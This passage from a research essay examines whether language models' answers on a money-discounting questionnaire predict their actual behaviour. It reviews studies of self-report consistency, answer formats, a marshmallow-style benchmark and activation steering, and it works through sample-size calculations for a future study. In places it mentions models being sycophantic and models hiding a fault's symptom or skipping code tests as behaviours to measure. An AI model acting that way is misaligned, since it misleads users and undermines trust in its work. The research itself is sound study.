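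Much of the agreement between a model's self-reports and its behavior within a conversation may come from the questionnaire itself. Once a model has written that it intends to resist pressure, that statement is part of the text it responds to next. In separate conversations, the models' statements about sycophancy stayed fairly stable but their behavior did not, and the correlation between the two disappeared. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation overall. Giving the models personas made their self-reports more stable across conversations but did not make their behavior match those reports.

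Risk-taking is the closest of these behaviors to patience, because it also involves choosing between uncertain or delayed gains. Its correlation was weak even within one conversation. A discounting questionnaire is also more like the Big Five than the specific questionnaire, because it asks about sums of money rather than about things like finishing a programming job properly.

### How the answer options change the result

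The Monetary Choice Questionnaire has no "it depends" option. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) showed how much this can matter in *Mind the Gap*, though they studied priorities among 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, rather than patience. They asked 24 models which of two values was more important, then inferred a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas.

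When models had to choose every time, the agreement between the two rankings varied widely. Allowing neutral answers to the direct questions, and leaving those answers out of the ranking, raised the correlation considerably, from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. But allowing neutral answers to the dilemmas as well lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models. Some models chose neutral answers so often that too few clear choices remained for a reliable ranking.

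So the same models can appear consistent or inconsistent depending on the options they are given. Forcing a choice may also make a model appear to have a preference when it has none. In the study by Mazyaki and colleagues, Gemini and Qwen often declined to choose between the payments or stated that they had no preferences. A questionnaire that accepts only "now" or "later" would still produce a discount rate, k, for such a model.

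In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash about general principles of morality, risk and fairness, then gave them specific cases. The models' choices often contradicted the principles they had endorsed, and a minor change in the case could reverse a choice. Like Kocielnik and colleagues, Gu and colleagues found that models tend to stay consistent with earlier answers in the same conversation, so they recommend a new conversation for each question.

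### Waiting for a second marshmallow

In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) measured something closer to patient behavior by turning the marshmallow test into a task for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. At each of 20 steps, the model received a message that another minute had passed and had to reply that it would either wait or eat the marshmallow. It earned one point for eating the marshmallow and two for waiting until the end.

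In about 76% of 19,200 runs, the model waited until the end. The odds of eating in any given minute were about 66 times as high when the model played a child as when it played an adult, and about 33 times as high when its character craved sweets as when the character was neutral about them. Without an assigned age or craving, the model waited in almost every run. The test therefore mostly shows how Gemini portrays a child or a person with a sweet tooth. No time passes between the steps, and the model has no appetite to resist. Manakina and colleagues also did not pair the task with a discounting questionnaire, so the results can't show whether patient answers about money are associated with waiting.

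Rios-Sialer and colleagues came closer to connecting the two with an experiment on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguishes short-term from long-term options, and strengthened or weakened it while the model was answering. At the best setting, this multiplied the odds of a long-term choice by about 3.4. The model's free writing also shifted from urgent problems toward long-range strategy. Choices and writing may therefore depend partly on the same internal process, although the change could also just make the model more likely to produce any text about the distant future. A stronger test would check whether the same change lowers k on the questionnaire and makes the model more thorough on a long task.

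## What the human record suggests for reading a model's answers

Nobody has tested whether a model's k predicts its behavior, so anyone interpreting Claude's score of 0.0016 has to rely mostly on research on humans. Most of the methods from that research apply to Claude, but the correlations don't.

### Why the human correlations do not transfer

A correlation between patience and saving describes how people rank against one another. If each person's patience and saving are expressed as distances from the group's average, in standard deviations, the best prediction for one person is

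expected saving = r × patience

With an r of 0.2, someone one standard deviation more patient than average should save 0.2 standard deviations more than average. The calculation needs r and the group's average and spread, and nobody knows any of these for language models. A person with a k of 0.0016 is patient compared with other people, but a model with the same k may be ordinary or even impatient compared with other models. Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B all had exactly this score. If most models share a score, the questionnaire can't predict any differences between them.

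Without the ranking, the low k doesn't support a conclusion about foresight. It wouldn't even for a human, because the average human discount rate changes so much with the method. Bartels and colleagues designed their 12 questions only to separate more patient people from less patient ones, not to estimate anyone's actual rate.

A correlation would also have different causes in a model than in a person. People have to live with the consequences of their money choices and habits, while a model has no rent to pay or old age to save for. It can't be short of cash, although a prompt can describe a shortage. When Mazyaki and colleagues told models to imagine a national disaster with scarce resources, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini leaned toward the sooner payment. When told to play a finance minister, they leaned toward the later one.

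A model's training text probably includes the questionnaire's 27 items, the scoring rules and the typical results, whereas the heroin addicts who answered the items in the 1990s had presumably never seen them before.

If a model's k is related to its behavior at all, the most likely reason is its training. The process that led it to choose the later money may also have led it to plan further ahead. But this gives no reason to expect a correlation of the same size as in people.

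### Methods worth copying

Validity has to be shown separately for each measure and behavior. In the separate-conversation tests by Kocielnik and colleagues, models' self-reports predicted honesty about confidence fairly well but did not predict sycophancy. A good result for one trait therefore gives little reason to trust a discounting score.

Researchers should also check whether a model's score stays the same when the questions are reworded. Retesting after some months, the usual check for people, reveals little about a model. Mazyaki and colleagues found that Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, whatever role the prompt assigned, so a retest would make them look perfectly reliable. Contreras measured the same tendencies in two ways, with statements to agree or disagree with and with short scenarios that offered four possible actions. The two formats ranked the 25 models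 in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07, so they can hardly have measured the same traits. For discounting, researchers could, for example, swap the order of the options, give dates instead of delays, and use amounts that appear in no published questionnaire.

In people, questions about health or food did not generally predict health behavior better than questions about money did. Asking about the behavior itself did help, as with the students' statement about trying to have extra money. A model that will write software could be asked to choose between a quick patch and a slower repair that prevents later faults. Its answer would probably predict its programming better than a choice between $55 now and $75 later. But the closer the question is to the behavior, the less can be inferred about patience in general from a successful prediction.

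A single behavior is a poor test of patience because other factors also affect it. For example, a model may skip software tests because its instructions limit the length of its answers. An index of many behaviors would be better, provided researchers decide in advance whether more or less of each behavior counts as patient, as Chabris and colleagues did.

Any link between a model's patient answers and its behavior must also remain after controlling for other predictors, most obviously general capability. A capable model may choose the later payment because it calculates the return correctly, and finish a long programming job because it is good at programming. Suppose capability correlates at 0.5 with patient answers and at 0.6 with thorough work. If nothing else connects patient answers to thorough work, they will correlate at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, about as strongly as patience correlates with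 anything in the large human surveys.

A model's capability may also affect how well questionnaires predict its choices. Among 16 of the models that Mahajan and colleagues tested, agreement between stated values and choices in dilemmas rose with the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale (rank correlation 0.58). The correlation appeared only when models could give neutral answers to the direct questions but had to choose in the dilemmas. Still, it is a reason not to assume that results from small models hold for large ones.

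Expert intuition is a poor substitute for this testing. In the forecasting study by Bartels and colleagues, the average expert's forecasts missed the true correlations by 0.14, while forecasting zero for all 36 behaviors would have missed by only about 0.08. The experts did have some idea which correlations would be larger, mostly for financial behaviors, where their averaged forecasts correlated at 0.75 with the results, compared with 0.23 for health behaviors. With so few behaviors, that difference could be due to chance. These specialists had decades of human data to draw on, and nobody has comparable experience with models, so a confident claim that a patient-sounding model will not cut corners deserves little weight.

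### Could models be more predictable than people?

The link is probably weaker in models. A person who takes the $55 usually wants the money, while a model may be writing what a typical participant would choose. Two models that imitate the same typical participant will get the same k, even if they behave differently on real tasks. Developers also train models in how to describe themselves, and Contreras suggests that this can lead a model to describe itself consistently as a helpful assistant without making its behavior match.

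But models are much easier to study. A researcher can ask one model thousands of questions in an afternoon, each in a new conversation, so that no answer influences the next. Averaging so many answers removes nearly all the random error that limits a 27-item questionnaire. Every model can also face exactly the same task, whereas people differ in income, family, local prices and luck. About three quarters of the variation in a typical behavior in the survey by Bartels and colleagues came from lasting causes other than patience. Suppose a behavior has a correlation of 0.10 with patience, so that patience explains 1% of the variation. If a researcher could remove three quarters of the variation, all of it unrelated to patience, the share would rise to

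0.01 / 0.25 = 4%

which is a correlation of 0.20. Models have other causes of variation, such as capability and the instructions they receive, but researchers can measure or control many of these.

The human figures therefore don't limit how high or low the correlation in models could be. It could be well above 0.2, zero, or even negative, as it was for implicit bias in the tests by Kocielnik and colleagues.

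### How many models a study needs

To compare models with one another, a researcher needs many of them. Studies usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result at the 5% level if the correlation is real. The number of independent models required is approximately

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / C)² + 3, where C = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. C is a rescaled version of r whose sampling error hardly depends on r. When r is 0.2, C is 0.203, and the formula gives (2.80 / 0.203)² + 3, or about 194 models.

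| True correlation | Independent models needed | Where a correlation of this size has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | about 1,600 | Patience and the median behavior (Bartels and colleagues) |
| 0.16 | about 305 | Patience and the health index (Bartels and colleagues) |
| 0.20 | about 194 | |
| 0.27 | about 106 | Patience and the financial index (Bartels and colleagues) |
| 0.40 | about 47 | Models' self-reported and rated verbosity (Contreras) |
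| 0.54 | about 25 | |

The study by Contreras included 25 models, which is enough to reliably detect only correlations of about 0.54 or more. In a study of this size, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.2, the study would detect it only about 16% of the time, and would then overestimate it about twofold or more. So a study of this size that finds no significant correlation can't show that k is useless.

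The word "independent" makes the problem worse. Models from one developer share training data and methods, and Contreras warns that 25 models from 17 developers amount to fewer than 25 separate cases. Suppose a study includes m models from each developer, and a share s of the variation in k and a share t of the variation in behavior lie between developers. If k and behavior are unrelated, the sampling variance of their correlation grows by a factor of about

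1 + (m − 1) × s × t

If s and t are both 0.5, the factor for 200 models, ten from each of 20 developers, is 1 + 9 × 0.25 = 3.25. The 200 models therefore provide about as much information as 62 independent ones, which is enough to detect a correlation of 0.35 but not 0.2. Adding dozens of slightly altered copies of the same open model would help even less.

### Many prompts, one model

An easier way to get more data is to test one model under many prompts or personas. Kocielnik and colleagues got nearly 600 observations per behavior this way. For comparing models, however, their sample size is still only 11, far below 194, and a sample that small could reliably detect only correlations above about 0.76.

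The extra observations address a different question, which is whether a prompt that makes a model give more patient answers also makes it behave more patiently. The answer could be yes for every model even if the models with the most patient answers were the least thorough. Suppose a prompt makes both model A and model B choose later payments more often and test their code more carefully. Model A could still give more patient answers than model B under every prompt and test its code less carefully.

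The correlation between a model's self-reports and its behavior can also differ between models. Kocielnik and colleagues found that the average correlation within a single conversation was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so generalizing from either model to the other would have been wrong.

A company choosing between models for a long project needs the comparison across models, while a company that wants to know whether a new system prompt will make its chosen model careless needs the comparison within that model, ideally over hundreds of prompts. Those prompts shouldn't mention time or patience, because if a prompt tells a model to think of the future and both its answers and its work change, the result may show only that the model follows instructions.

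### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would begin with a questionnaire that uses new amounts and varies the delay and the percentage gain independently, because on the original 27 items a model can look patient even if the dates don't affect its choices. Each model would answer thousands of questions in several wordings. The researchers would first check that the amount needed for a model to choose the later payment rises with the delay, a pattern that most of the small models tested by Tak and colleagues did not show. The share of models that fail this check would also be worth reporting.

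The researchers would then observe perhaps 20 behaviors in separate conversations that don't mention the questionnaire. For instance, they could record whether a model tests its code, fixes the cause of a fault rather than just hiding the symptom, keeps notes for later stages of a job, and advises users to save money. Automatic checks and human raters should score the behaviors, since other language models may share the tested models' biases.

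Combining the 20 behaviors into an index would reduce the number of models needed. If each behavior had a correlation of 0.10 with patience, detecting the link between patience and a single behavior would take about 780 independent models. If the behaviors correlated with one another at 0.07, as the health behaviors did in people, the index would have a correlation of about 0.29 with patience, and about 90 models would be enough. But differences in capability probably make behaviors correlate more strongly with one another in models than in people. If that correlation were 0.3, the study would need about 260 models.

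The analysis would include capability, size, release date, developer and a simple self-rating of thoroughness as rival predictors. It would also test the predictions on models from developers left out of the fitting. Otherwise the questionnaire might seem to work only because the answers reflect a developer's style.

It would take an experiment to show whether patience causes the behavior. Researchers could train some copies of an open model to make patient money choices and others to make impatient ones, then see whether the copies differ in how they write code. A third group, trained to pick the larger of two immediate sums, would show whether the training had taught patience or just a tendency to pick larger numbers. Researchers could also adjust the model's internal activity directly, as Rios-Sialer and colleagues did. They found that strong adjustments made the model's writing worse.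 The same damage might make its code careless, so researchers would need to compare the results with those from equally strong random adjustments.

A null result from a large enough study would be informative. With 194 independent models and an observed correlation of zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.14 to 0.14. That would rule out a link as strong as the one between patience and the financial index in people, and leave little reason to choose a model by its k.
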